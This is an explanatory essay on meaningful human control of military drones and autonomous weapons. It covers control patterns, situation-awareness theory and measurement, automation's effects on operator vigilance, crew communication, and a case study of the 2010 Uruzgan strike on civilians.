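| 5. Human-machine teaming | Joint activity | Intermittently | Humans and machines | Justified trust in the team | AI that can coordinate with people; a human who stays ready to step in |

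The paper's example of pattern 2 is the crew of a Reaper drone, and its example of pattern 3 is a munition that searches for radars. Van Diggelen and colleagues say that pattern 5 is not yet feasible. They treat moral awareness as part of the other kinds of awareness, so it has no pattern of its own. It requires an operator in pattern 1 to notice who would suffer now and one in pattern 3 to imagine who might suffer later.

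Sharkey's level 5 covers every weapon that attacks without a human involved at the time, while the framework's patterns 3 and 4 divide such weapons by what somebody had to know beforehand. But pattern 1 is broader than any one of Sharkey's first four levels. It includes both steering a drone by hand and supervising one that mostly runs itself, so levels 1 to 4 can all fit inside it. A designer who has settled on pattern 1 therefore still has to decide between approval and veto, a choice that could matter a great deal to the goatherd.

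### Choosing a pattern

The paper's general rule is to use a higher-numbered pattern only for a compelling reason. The four reasons it gives are that the operation is too fast for people to keep up, the machine has to stay silent to avoid detection, the link is poor, or there are too many machines for people to steer. Unpredictability and risk are reasons to use a lower-numbered pattern. The higher patterns are harder to build and test. They also make it harder to say who is responsible, because more people may share control and indirect control gives them more room to evade blame. The designer must also check that the pattern's other requirements can be met, so pattern 1 can't be used without a reliable link.

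The numbering is an imperfect guide. Pattern 2 helps when one operator has too much to do, but not when the link is jammed, because extra operators can't see any more without a signal. The paper introduces pattern 4 for places too unpredictable for anyone to write out the machine's actions in advance, yet the pattern still requires the operator to anticipate what the machine will meet there. It presumably suits cases where she can foresee the kinds of people and objects along the machine's route, but not the route itself.

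The rule offers no good option for a mission in a crowded town where the enemy jams the radio, because real-time control is impossible and the town is too unpredictable for patterns 3 and 4. Van Diggelen and colleagues hope that pattern 5 will eventually combine the advantages of both approaches. Until then, the remaining option is the 2023 chapter's recommendation to keep autonomous systems out of contexts they cannot handle. The chapter calls the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its "moral operational design domain", and accepts that for some systems no such conditions exist.

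Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose using if-then rules to choose the level of control instead. The "if" part describes the mission, the place and how the weapon performs its task. The "then" part states which level the law would require for each use, from five levels slightly modified from Sharkey's. A commander could not drop to a lower level just because the operation had sped up. But these rules set how humans and machines share control, so they would still need something like the awareness column above to establish whether the human can do her share.

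### The radio link fails

Suppose a brigade wants to destroy a lorry-mounted rocket launcher that uses a mountain road at night. It has one armed drone and a good radio link. The mission is slow, needs no radio silence and involves a single machine, so none of the four reasons for a higher pattern applies, and the brigade uses pattern 1. The operator watches the video and decides whether to fire. She has to know whether the lorry on the screen carries the launcher and who is near it at that moment. If she cannot fly the drone and study the picture at the same time, the brigade can add a sensor operator and an analyst who knows the valley, which is pattern 2.

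Then the enemy starts jamming the link, and neither pattern will work. Under pattern 3, the commander could tell the drone before launch to attack only a vehicle that matches the launcher's shape and heat, only on the four kilometres of road above the last village, and only for the next half hour. Otherwise it must come back. She now needs to know who else might be on that road in that half hour, such as a family fleeing the village or herders bringing their goats down late. If the army has closed the road and checked it, this may be good enough.

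Under pattern 4, she would tell the drone to find and destroy launchers in the valley. She would also have to know what else the drone might mistake for a launcher, such as a lorry carrying drainpipes, and whether it would fire at a launcher parked beside a house. Giving the drone this extra freedom requires her to know more and gains her little on a single stretch of road. If the launcher moves into the village, prior control is no longer acceptable, and the brigade has to restore the link, use another weapon or leave the launcher alone.

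If the link fails before launch, the commander can still consult a map and someone who knows the herders. If it fails in flight, the drone has only the instructions it took off with, and it is too late for her to consider what might be on the road. Any mission that begins under pattern 1 with an unreliable link is therefore partly a pattern 3 mission, and before take-off someone has to do the thinking that pattern 3 requires. An order to return home as soon as the link drops requires the least foresight.

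### What twelve experts made of eight systems

In *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems* (2025), Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince studied how experts think about control when they aren't given a framework. They interviewed four human-factors specialists, four engineers or AI researchers, three philosophers and one military expert, from Australia and the Netherlands. Each two-hour interview used a repertory grid, a method that the psychologist George Kelly introduced in 1955. The interviewer shows three items and asks which two are alike and how they differ from the third. Given a cat, a dog and an elephant, someone might pair the cat and the dog as suitable pets. "Suitable as a pet" and "not suitable as a pet" then become the ends of a scale, which Kelly called a construct, and the person rates every item on it from 1 to 5.

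The items here were eight systems: a car, a Reaper drone, a munition that attacks radars, a mini-drone that kills people by recognising their faces, a robot that takes orders through a chatbot, a robot teammate, a computer virus like Stuxnet, and an agent that spreads propaganda. The experts produced 156 constructs. The researchers merged 111 of these into 17 common ones, found that 26 were each unique to one person, and set the rest aside as unclear.

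The experts overlapped very little. The researchers measured the overlap between two experts by dividing the number of constructs they shared by the number of different constructs the two had used between them:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The average over all pairs was 0.1755, about what two people would score if they each named ten constructs and had three in common (3/17 ≈ 0.176). No construct came up in all twelve interviews. The researchers know of no other repertory-grid study that uses this measure, so they cannot say whether the figure is unusually low.

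Machine autonomy came up most often (16 mentions), followed by destructiveness (14), the timing of control (12) and whether the system has a physical body (11). Situation awareness had 6 mentions and training had 3. Anticipation and system understanding are not among the 17 common constructs, although patterns 3 and 4 depend on them. The experts may have taken them for granted, or these ideas may not yet have spread beyond the people who work on them.

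The researchers also measured how much ratings of the same construct differed. The experts largely agreed about which systems are lethal (an average standard deviation of 0.5) and about the timing of control (0.7). They differed much more over trust, training and moral sensitivity (1.4 each), and most over whether the human and the system form a team (2.1). That last figure comes from only three mentions and is close to the maximum for three ratings on a five-point scale. One person who understood the scale differently could therefore account for much of it.

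In the interviews, some experts thought the face-recognising mini-drone highly immoral because its software was unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and the munition that attacks radars. Some liked the chatbot robot and the robot teammate because both keep a human close to the decisions. Others objected that people could give such robots orders so broad that nobody would notice the orders were immoral. The study does not break the results down by discipline, so it cannot show whether these differences reflect the experts' professions, and one military expert is too few to represent the military.

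### How well the framework holds up

Of the framework's three dimensions, the study most clearly supports timing, which experts raised often and rated consistently. It gives some support to the distinction between actions and goals, since six mentions concerned how precise or open the instructions are. The boundary between patterns 3 and 4 looks weaker, because the radar-hunting munition (pattern 3) and the face-recognising drone (pattern 4) formed one of the clearest clusters in the experts' ratings. But the clusters reflect everything the experts cared about, including that neither weapon can be recalled, so the experts may still have seen the difference in what the operator has to know. The study is also not an independent test of the framework, because van Diggelen and Boshuijzen-van Burken worked on both papers and helped choose the eight systems.

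Van Diggelen and colleagues admit that their choice of five patterns "may seem somewhat arbitrary", but defend it by saying that the five represent the most important classes of military systems under debate. The choice leaves gaps. For example, it omits the mix of prior limits and last-minute control that the 2023 chapter described as usually best, although the drone on the mountain road needs it.

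The framework is also a conceptual proposal. Its claim that pattern 3 requires anticipatory awareness is nearly true by definition, because a person who will not be watching has to think ahead. Experiments would have to determine how much awareness is enough and whether a commander can reach it in the time she has. According to the paper, anticipatory awareness and system understanding are far less well known than situation awareness, and researchers still have to find out how to assess the interfaces meant to support them.

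Finally, each pattern in the framework involves a robot that acts and a human who controls it, so the framework does not fit software that only recommends a target (a later section covers such software). The robot can be a swarm if people can treat it as a single system. But Boardman and McNeish warn that people can control each system separately and still lose control of the combination. In the valley, one officer might correctly expect her sensors to report every armed man, and another might correctly expect his drone to attack whatever the sensors report as a fighter. Neither would necessarily foresee that the two systems together could attack a goatherd carrying a rifle.

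## Situation awareness of one operator in real time

In the simplest of the five patterns, one person controls a machine while it acts, and to do so she needs situation awareness. The term comes from military aviation, where fighter pilots used it to mean keeping track of a dogfight. Most researchers now use the three-level definition that the engineer Mica Endsley gave in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). At the first level, a person perceives the objects and events around her. At the second, she comprehends what they mean for her task, and at the third, she projects what they will do in the near future.

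### Three levels and a small drone

Suppose a soldier flies a small drone over a road that her patrol will use in ten minutes. Her tablet shows the drone's video, height, battery level and signal strength. She sees a pickup truck beside a culvert (a pipe that carries a stream under the road), two men, and some long tubes on the ground. This is perception, and it already depends on where she has pointed the camera, so it doesn't include a third person behind the truck.

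She has to infer what the men are doing. The tubes could be irrigation pipe or part of a bomb, and both would look the same on her screen. To decide which is more likely, she uses facts she knows from elsewhere, for example that it is planting season, or that a bomb went off at this culvert last year. This inference is called comprehension, and she relies on it for projection, which is predicting what will happen next. Farmers will probably still be at work when the patrol arrives, while bombers will probably have left and the road will be dangerous.

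The operator commands the drone to fly lower for a closer look. The two men at the culvert hear it and run. This looks much more suspicious than what she saw a minute ago, but her command made them run, and farmers would run from a drone too. If she forgets this, she will count the running as evidence that they are bombers. Comprehension therefore includes knowing which changes on the screen she caused.

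Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a loop that starts with situation awareness. The operator assesses the situation, thinks of possible actions, picks one and instructs the machine, and the machine's action changes what she sees next. They note that theories of situation awareness do not always define where a situation ends. They also count moral awareness as part of situation awareness. On their account, a soldier who correctly identifies two farmers but does not notice that she is filming a family in their courtyard would have incomplete situation awareness.

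In Endsley's theory, attention and working memory are the main limits on awareness. The soldier cannot watch the men, the battery and the far end of the road at once, and she will soon forget some of what she has seen. She can partly overcome these limits with mental models, which are stored understandings of how things usually go. Someone who has watched many irrigation crews, for example, can recognise one at a glance. She also uses her goals to decide what to look at. But mental models and goals can mislead her too. If she has orders to look for bombers, and has mostly seen films of bombers, she may quickly mistake a farmer for one.

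Projection in this sense extends what is happening now, such as the path of a moving truck, by only seconds or minutes. Imagining situations that have not begun to develop requires anticipatory awareness, which a later section covers.

### Freezing the simulation

Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) measures an operator's awareness during a realistic simulation. The experimenter stops the simulation without warning, the screens go blank, and the operator answers questions about the situation at that instant. The simulator has a record of the right answers, so nobody has to judge how aware the operator seemed. In *Measurement of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995), Endsley reported two studies of the technique's validity and of whether the freezes disturb the awareness they measure. She concluded that they do not.

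Here is an invented result for two trainees who each watched the culvert in a simulator. The experimenter froze the simulation four times and asked ten questions each time.

| Level | Example question | Trainee A | Trainee B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many people are near the truck? | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Comprehension | What are the men doing? | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
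| Projection | Where will they be when the patrol arrives? | 2 of 8 (25%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Total | | 24 of 40 (60%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |

The totals are identical, even though trainee A sees nearly everything and understands almost none of it. If each comprehension question had three possible answers, someone who guessed every time would also get about four out of twelve. A better camera would not help her. She should not have the authority to strike on her own judgement, since that decision depends on the questions she gets wrong. She could still be a good spotter if she reports only what she sees, such as "two men with tubes", and someone else judges what the tubes are for.

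Trainee B should not have that authority yet either. He understands more of what he sees, but he misses two objects in five, and a missed object could be a child behind the truck.

Twelve questions are too few to give a precise score. If they are treated as independent, the usual 95 per cent interval for trainee A's true rate of comprehension runs from about 10 to 65 per cent, so a force would need many more freezes before using the scores to make career decisions. An average also counts all questions equally. An operator who gets 39 out of 40 right has an excellent score, but that score does not justify letting her fire if her one mistake was to think that a surrendering man was reaching for a weapon.

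In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks questions without freezing the task, while the operator keeps working with her screens in view. The experimenter usually checks that she is ready before asking a question, and records how long she takes to answer. A quick, correct answer means that she knew the information or knew where to find it. This seems fairer to people who deliberately leave information on the display instead of memorising it, who would score lower on SAGAT. The drawback is that a question can change the operator's awareness. For example, asking whether anyone is behind the truck also suggests that she check there.

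The third common method is to ask operators to rate themselves. In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, or SART, they rate the demands on their attention (D), the supply of attention they had available (S), and their understanding of the situation (U). The score is:

SA = U − (D − S)

An operator who rates her understanding at 5, her supply at 5 and the demands at 2 gets a SART score of 5 − (2 − 5) = 8. If she rates the demands at 6 on a busier day and everything else the same, she gets 4. Her score halves even though she reports understanding the situation just as well, so SART partly measures how hard the work was.

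A worse problem for control is that people cannot rate what they do not know they are missing. Trainee A might give her understanding a 6 because she does not know that she is misreading the tubes. Downes (2025), in *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk*, describes a Macquarie University study in which drivers who used automation overestimated their situation awareness and their readiness to respond. They also recognised hazards more slowly than drivers who had their hands on the wheel. Self-ratings can still help to find overconfidence when compared with an objective score, but on their own they are poor grounds for letting anyone supervise a weapon.

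### Is the concept circular?

An investigator reasons in a circle if he concludes that an operator fired at the wrong target because she had lost situation awareness, and his only evidence for the loss is that she fired at the wrong target. The psychologist John Flach warned against this circular reasoning in the 1990s. Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel later called situation awareness a folk model, meaning a familiar label that seems to explain the many different things people apply it to, but that no observation could disprove.

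A second criticism is that the three levels encourage analysts to judge awareness with hindsight. Analysts compare the operator's picture of the situation with the world and call every difference a loss of awareness. But an investigator decides which details mattered only after the accident, when he already knows that the child behind the truck was important and the colour of the truck was not. At the time, the operator was busy with what her task seemed to require.

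The usual reply to the first criticism is that awareness can be measured separately from the outcome, since a SAGAT score exists before anyone fires. If operators with high scores performed no better than the rest, the theory's prediction would be wrong. This reply works only if researchers test the prediction honestly, and whether they have done so is disputed. In 2019, Endsley published a synthesis of studies linking awareness to performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) objected in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that she had used statistical significance to score and select the results.

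In an experiment with thirty people, a correlation has to reach about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the usual level. If the true correlation between awareness and performance were 0.2, every positive result that passed the significance filter would overstate it by a factor of at least 1.8, and so would an average of those results. With enough experiments, a true correlation of zero would also look positive.

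*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a newer meta-analysis of 265 effect sizes from 87 studies published between 2000 and 2024, found a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. This suggests that the awareness measures capture something useful, though the association may partly reflect capable people scoring well on both. Because the association is only moderate, an operator can still act badly despite understanding a situation, or succeed by luck without understanding it.

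The charge of circularity is right about many accident reports, but it seems wrong when awareness was measured beforehand. The second criticism is harder to answer in general, because whoever writes the SAGAT questions decides what matters. For the use of force, though, the law settles part of this in advance by requiring an attacker to find out who the target is, whether he is still fighting, and which civilians are within reach. The criticism still applies to anything the law does not list, such as the family in the courtyard.

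### How supervision erodes awareness

If the soldier's drone flies itself and she only has to watch, she is often less aware of the situation than if she flew it herself, even though she has less to do. Endsley and Esther Kiris (1995) studied this by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice using rules taken from experts, and then letting the program fail. People with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept while the program worked.

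Boredom, complacency and changes in the feedback an operator gets are possible reasons for the loss of situation awareness, but the results pointed mainly to the shift from active to passive processing. An operator who has to choose a route must take in the map, compare the options and notice what would make each a bad idea, while one who is given a recommended route can press "accept" without doing any of this. If the program then fails, the operator who only accepted recommendations has to start from the beginning, whereas one who had been choosing the routes already knows most of what she needs.

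A meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) looked for the same pattern in 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment and calculated Kendall's τ, which measures how well two rankings agree. If C is the number of pairs of conditions in which more automation went with a higher result, and D the number in which it went with a lower one, then without ties:

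τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

With three degrees of automation there are three pairs. If awareness fell in two of them and rose in one, τ = (1 − 2)/3 ≈ −0.33. A value of −1 would mean that awareness fell at every step. The averages across the experiments were:

| Outcome as automation increased | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
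| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

Automation improves ordinary performance but makes failures worse. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher a tree is, the harder it falls. Endsley and Kiris's experiment is one of the clearest cases, with a τ of −0.84 both for awareness and for performance after the automation failed.

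The average result for awareness is weaker than it looks, and only just statistically significant. Awareness fell in five of the eleven experiments, did not change in four, and rose in two. One of the two was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, where people were more aware when the system chose between the options. The ranking method also counted every non-significant difference as a tie, which may have hidden some real effects.

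Onnasch and colleagues suspected that the important step was from automation that helps people understand a situation to automation that selects or carries out an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the average τ for performance after a breakdown was −0.90. That is a very large effect, but it appears to come from only two experiments, because the other four have no result for that outcome. It supports, but does not prove, the view that people who may have to take over should keep choosing the actions themselves.

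*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014), an older experiment, tested this division of labour with weapons. In one condition, a computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled the weapon's release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task in this condition than under full automation, and the study recommends leaving the release to them on grounds of performance alone. Sharkey's level 3 divides the work in much the same way, and he rejects it because people approve wrong targets. These conclusions can both be right, because a pilot who stays alert to release the weapon may respond quickly to a warning light and still accept the computer's wrong identification of a target.

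### Two recent experiments

In *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) gave 204 students a simulated air traffic control task. The students had to prevent conflicts, in which aircraft come too close to each other. For half of the students, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. For the other half, it only highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the students had to decide which pairs would actually conflict and move one aircraft. In both groups, the automation dealt correctly with 24 of 30 conflicts, and the students had to catch the six it missed.

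Students with the fuller automation took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts (d = 0.46, a little under half a standard deviation). The two groups did not differ significantly in how many conflicts they caught. The study therefore partly replicates the lumberjack effect, in speed but not in accuracy. The researchers did not measure awareness, so the study cannot show that lost awareness caused the delay.

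A second experiment only partly supported the lesson that less automation is safer. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues, 2025) used a similar task with 192 participants and let the automation fail only once. When people had both highlighting and automatic resolution and only the resolution failed, the highlighting still drew their attention to the conflict. They noticed the failure 23.6 seconds faster than people who had automatic resolution alone, and slightly fewer missed it. But when people had only the highlighting and it failed, the share who missed the conflict was 42 percentage points higher than among people who had only automatic resolution.

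Those participants still had to decide and act for themselves, which should have kept them aware, but Bowden and colleagues suggest that the participants relied on the highlighting to tell them where to look. The difference between the two experiments may be related to how often the automation failed. People who see a system miss six times in thirty learn to keep checking, while people who have only seen it be right do not. A weapon that is nearly always right would be closer to the second experiment. Boxes drawn around armed men on the soldier's screen could therefore make her worse at noticing an armed man without one.

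It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a battlefield. In 14 of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis the participants were students, and both recent experiments used simplified versions of a controller's job. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such findings carry over to complex real systems. They share the view of Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied industrial accidents, that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. If they are right, nobody can infer from laboratory results that trained soldiers would perform well, either.

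### A time budget for stepping in

Awareness that arrives too late is of no use to the people under the weapon. A supervisor who receives an alert has to notice it, reorient herself (find the right place on the screen and work out what the machine is doing and who is there), decide, and transmit a command that the machine then obeys. These four steps have to fit into the alert's lead time, which is the time between the alert and the last moment at which a command can change the outcome:

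t(notice) + t(reorient) + t(decide) + t(transmit) ≤ lead time

Suppose an armed drone warns its supervisor 25 seconds before it is due to fire. On average, she needs 4 seconds to notice the alert, 11 to reorient, and 6 to decide, and her command takes another 2 to reach the drone and take effect. The total is 23 seconds, so she seems to have 2 seconds to spare.

This is too optimistic because it uses averages. If her total time varies with a standard deviation of 6 seconds and roughly follows a bell curve, she will be too late about 37 per cent of the time. To succeed 95 per cent of the time, she would need a lead time of about 33 seconds. If fuller automation slowed her by the 12 seconds that Griffiths and colleagues measured, her average would be 35 seconds and she would usually be too late. Their figure comes from students doing a different task, so it cannot give an exact delay for drone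 operators, but it is several times larger than the margin.

The operator in Trabucco's scenario had 15 seconds. After 4 seconds to notice and 2 to transmit, she would have had 9 left to reorient and decide, but the supervisor here needs 17 for those two steps. A faster radio link would save at most 2 seconds. Reorienting takes longer than any other step, and it is the step where having paid attention before the alert helps.

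Engineers can give the operator more time by having the drone warn earlier, but this causes more false alarms because less is certain 60 seconds before an attack than 25 seconds before it. People who get many false alarms tend to respond more slowly to the next alarm. No setting removes this trade-off, but it is much less dangerous if the drone holds fire until the operator answers.

The budget does not apply to failures that the machine does not detect. No alert sounds, so the first term in the sum, the time to notice, has no upper limit. For example, software may classify a farmer as a fighter with high confidence and give no warning. The failures in both air traffic experiments were of this kind, because the participants had to find the missed conflicts without an alarm.

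With newer systems, an operator may need more time to understand the situation and have less time to act. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether they still work for agentic systems, which pursue goals over many steps and choose their own tools and sources. Such systems can change with use and hand tasks to one another. According to the paper, this erodes the operator's mental model of the system, so she presumably needs longer to reorient. Delegation between agents also speeds everything up, which leaves less time between a failure and its consequences. Richard and colleagues conclude that an operator's presence does not prove oversight. They do not assess how to prove it, because that would require experiments with people, which their review did not cover.

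### Friendly aircraft and the Patriot

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing everyone on board. Patriot is a ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. On their radar display, its operators see an aircraft only as a track, a moving symbol with information that sensors and software have attached to it.

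In Endsley's terms, an operator can perceive the display perfectly and still fail at the second level, comprehension. If the software labels an aircraft coming in to land as an incoming missile, she may report the symbol, its speed and its heading correctly but believe that a missile is approaching. Her projection will then also be wrong, because she will expect an impact instead of a landing. She would get full marks on a SAGAT test that asked only about the display.

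How likely a label is to be correct depends partly on facts the label does not show. A hypothetical air-defence system recognises every hostile missile and mislabels only one friendly aircraft in a thousand as a missile. If the enemy fires ten missiles while friendly aircraft make 10,000 flights, the system will put the label "missile" on all ten missiles and on about ten aircraft, so about half of its warnings will be false. With 1,000 friendly flights, it would mislabel only about one aircraft, and about 91 per cent of its warnings would be correct. The screen looks the same in both cases, so the crew has to know how much friendly traffic is in the air to judge how far to trust the label. An operator who knows only that the system "makes one mistake in a thousand" will trust the label far too much in the first case.

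This is harder than the case of the drone over the road because a real missile leaves the crew only seconds to act, and the crew may be its target. Waiting can kill people on the ground if the track is a missile, but firing kills the aircrew if it is an aircraft. Singapore's delegate raised this case in Geneva. But a crew can learn some of what it needs long before a track appears, including where friendly aircraft will fly that day and what the system tends to confuse with a missile. If the crew knows this at the start of its watch, it can use the few seconds after the label appears to check the track against the flight plan.

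Some tracks leave more time to decide. Holding fire is also much less risky if the tracked object is heading for empty desert or the crew has shelter. A single standing rule for all tracks, whether to fire unless someone objects or to hold unless someone approves, does not account for these differences.

### One supervisor, many machines

Armed forces would like one person to supervise many machines. DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a programme called OFFSET that aimed to let small infantry units use large swarms of drones and ground robots in cities. For the supervisor's awareness, the number of machines matters in a fairly simple way. If each one needs s seconds of her attention every T seconds, she can look after at most this many:

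N = T / s

If each drone takes 8 seconds of an operator's time every two minutes, one operator could handle N = 120/8 = 15 drones. That would leave no time for alerts, radio calls or rest, and it assumes that the operator loses no time switching between drones.

Alerts further reduce the number of drones one person can supervise. Suppose that three drones raise an alert at once, each with a lead time of 60 seconds, and that the supervisor again needs 23 seconds for each. She finishes the first after 23 seconds, the second after 46 and the third after 69, which is nine seconds too late, even though the lead time was more than double what a single alert requires. Alerts are also likely to come together, because drones in the same street will meet the same crowd.

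Alternatively, the supervisor could treat the swarm as a single system, as van Diggelen and colleagues allow, instead of watching machines one by one. The supervisor would then perceive the area the swarm covers, comprehend what it is doing as a group, and project where it will be in a few minutes. This makes the information manageable but hides what individual drones are doing. For example, a display might correctly show that the swarm has searched 80 per cent of a district without showing that one drone is hovering over a funeral.

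Such exceptions become common as the swarm grows. If each drone has a 1 per cent chance of meeting a situation that requires human judgement during the mission, a supervisor with one drone will rarely have to step in. If she has a hundred drones and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one meets such a situation is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. She then has to find any such drone among the many that are doing nothing unusual.

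Two of the eleven experiments with awareness results in the 2014 meta-analysis dealt with unmanned aircraft, and neither found that more automation raised or lowered operators' awareness. Workload is a clearer concern. In an air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, students rated their workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes. For each point a student's rating rose above their own average, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next conflict that the automation missed. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect (a factor of 1.40). The students were watching about eight unarmed aircraft at a time.

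A supervisor with more drones on her screen would therefore probably miss more failures, unless automation reduces her workload enough to compensate. The consequences depend on what a drone does while it waits for her. An overloaded supervisor loses targets and battery time if each drone circles until she answers, but if each drone attacks unless she objects, the third in the queue fires nine seconds before she can stop it.

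## Awareness spread across a crew

When one operator has too much to watch, an armed force can divide the work among several people so that each has less to track (pattern 2 in the framework of van Diggelen and colleagues). But a crew member who learns of a danger to people on the ground and can't stop the attack must tell someone who can.

### Two theories of what a crew knows

In Endsley's account of teams, each member needs only the situation awareness that his or her own job requires. When two jobs require the same fact, both people should have the same version of it. Endsley calls this overlap shared situation awareness. For example, a drone's pilot and sensor operator must both know which of two trucks is the target, but only the pilot needs to watch the fuel.

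In *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems*, Stanton, Stewart and colleagues define distributed situation awareness as the knowledge that is active in the whole system of people and instruments for a particular task. In their example, a gas meter shows a high reading, and the firefighter carrying it decides to leave the building. His commander sees him pause in the doorway and pulls the crew out. The commander has not seen the meter, and nobody has spoken. The meter, the firefighter and the commander have different information, but it is enough because it is compatible and arrives in time.

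Stanton and colleagues attribute awareness to a gas meter only in the sense that it holds relevant information. The difference between holding information and being aware of it as a person is matters for meaningful human control, because a court can ask only the firefighter why he ignored a reading.

The researchers also studied a simulated frigate operations room at a Royal Navy school. They listened to the crew's radio traffic, interviewed an expert and drew a network of 64 "knowledge objects", such as range, threat and intent. Twelve of these had five or more links to others. Ten of the twelve were active while the crew engaged targets, but "intelligence" was active only during planning. If a planner learns that refugees use a certain road, the people who fire later will know only if somebody passes it on. The network describes what a crew draws on, but it is not evidence that crews organised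 this way perform better.

A designer who follows Endsley looks for the facts that people in two jobs both need and puts them on a shared display or in a joint briefing. She can test the result by asking both people the same question and comparing their answers with the truth. A designer who follows Stanton and colleagues lists who learns each fact first, who needs it, and how it gets to them. She also has to make sure that people know whom to ask, which is called "meta-SA". Stanton and colleagues think the links between people matter more than what any one person knows, and warn that making everyone share everything can cause delay and distraction.

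The evidence on how much a team should communicate is mixed. Sorensen, in *Distributed Situation Awareness*, found that more effective teams communicated a lot and in a different pattern from less effective ones, which suggests that frequent communication need not be harmful. Saner (2009) found that in a military command structure, people further from the central hub team had better shared awareness. People at a hub may deal with so many different jobs that they have less in common with any one colleague. If so, a common display will help them little, and they need good links to their colleagues instead.

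### What a Reaper crew has to tell one another

The MQ-9 Reaper is a large armed drone that a crew flies by satellite from a ground control station. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe four crew roles, each of which makes its holder aware of a different part of the situation.

| Member | Learns first | Needs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Where the aircraft is, its fuel and its weapons | Who is at the target, and whether the crew may fire |
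| Sensor operator | What the camera shows at this moment | What to look for, and where |
| Mission coordinator | What the mission is for, and what other units report | What the crew can see now |
| Intelligence analyst | What the images probably mean, including signs of civilians | Why the crew suspects these people, and a closer view where the images are unclear |

Before a strike, the analyst's judgement, including any doubts, has to reach the pilot. The pilot and sensor operator have to confirm that they mean the same vehicle. A commander on the ground, outside the crew, often authorises the strike. The crew then has to tell him who is there and what it could not establish, and he has to tell the crew where friendly troops are and what he wants to achieve. Anyone who sees a child also needs a quick way to tell the others to stop, up to the moment the weapon hits.

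Van Diggelen and colleagues think the Reaper's design lets the crew build this picture together, because the pilot and sensor operator sit side by side, the video is sharp enough to show civilians, and the link is secure and reliable. A crew flying an older drone, the MQ-1 Predator, over Afghanistan in February 2010 had a similar arrangement.

### The Uruzgan strike

Early on 21 February, American special forces and about 30 Afghan soldiers and police landed near the village of Khod in Uruzgan province to look for a bomb factory. They intercepted Taliban radio calls for fighters to prepare an attack. A gunship then found three vehicles a few miles to the north, driving towards the village.

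The Predator crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for almost four hours. Image analysts in Florida, called screeners, watched the same video. According to HuffPost's *Kill Chain*, the screeners' conclusions passed through three people before reaching the commander who could authorise a strike. The screeners sent them by text chat to the crew's mission intelligence coordinator, who told the pilot. The pilot then radioed an air controller on the ground, who stood beside the commander.

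*The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians* (Holder, 2021) traces the exchanges using the transcript in the file of Major General Timothy McHale's official US investigation.

| Local time | What happened | What people made of it |
|---|---|---|
| 04:55 | The gunship reports three vehicles | The controller calls them "bad" and says he needs enough evidence to attack |
| 05:12 | The Predator crew has just arrived and can't identify any weapons | The pilot reports "definite tactical movement" |
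| 05:37 | A screener reports at least one child near a vehicle | The sensor operator and pilot dispute it |
| 05:41 | The crew sees a scuffle beside a truck | The pilot reports the possible use of human shields |
| About 06:30 | The passengers have stopped to pray, and the crew and screeners think they see two weapons | The commander decides to let the vehicles come closer |
| 06:40 | The vehicles are driving west, away from the troops | The pilot reports that they are following a ridgeline |
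| 07:08 | They are still driving west | The controller says they are either flanking his team or avoiding contact |
| 07:38 | The pilot passes on a count of 21 men, no women and two "possible" children | Within two minutes the children have become "adolescents" |
| 08:46 | Helicopters destroy the vehicles | Within six minutes, someone reports women in the wreckage |

The passengers were more than 30 civilians, and the strike killed up to 23 of them and injured 12, according to U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010). Nobody in the vehicles had a weapon.

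### How the picture became distorted

The report about children became weaker at each step. The screener's original message did not contain the word "possible", and Holder notes that the crew had no authority to change a screener's call. When the controller asked whether these were teenagers or toddlers, the sensor operator guessed about twelve, and the pilot changed this to early teens. A screener agreed to "adolescents". The controller said he would tell the commander, but added that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. "Adolescents" may have been a fair description, but a child in the convoy was also a reason to ask whether these were fighters at all, and Holder finds no one in the transcript raising that possibility.

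Other messages gave the commander a conclusion when the commander needed an observation. Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)* reports that the pilot did not consult the screeners before he mentioned human shields. The sensor operator had thought two men were wrestling. The calls made by then were enough for the commander to start requesting more air support, though there was very little evidence for most of them.

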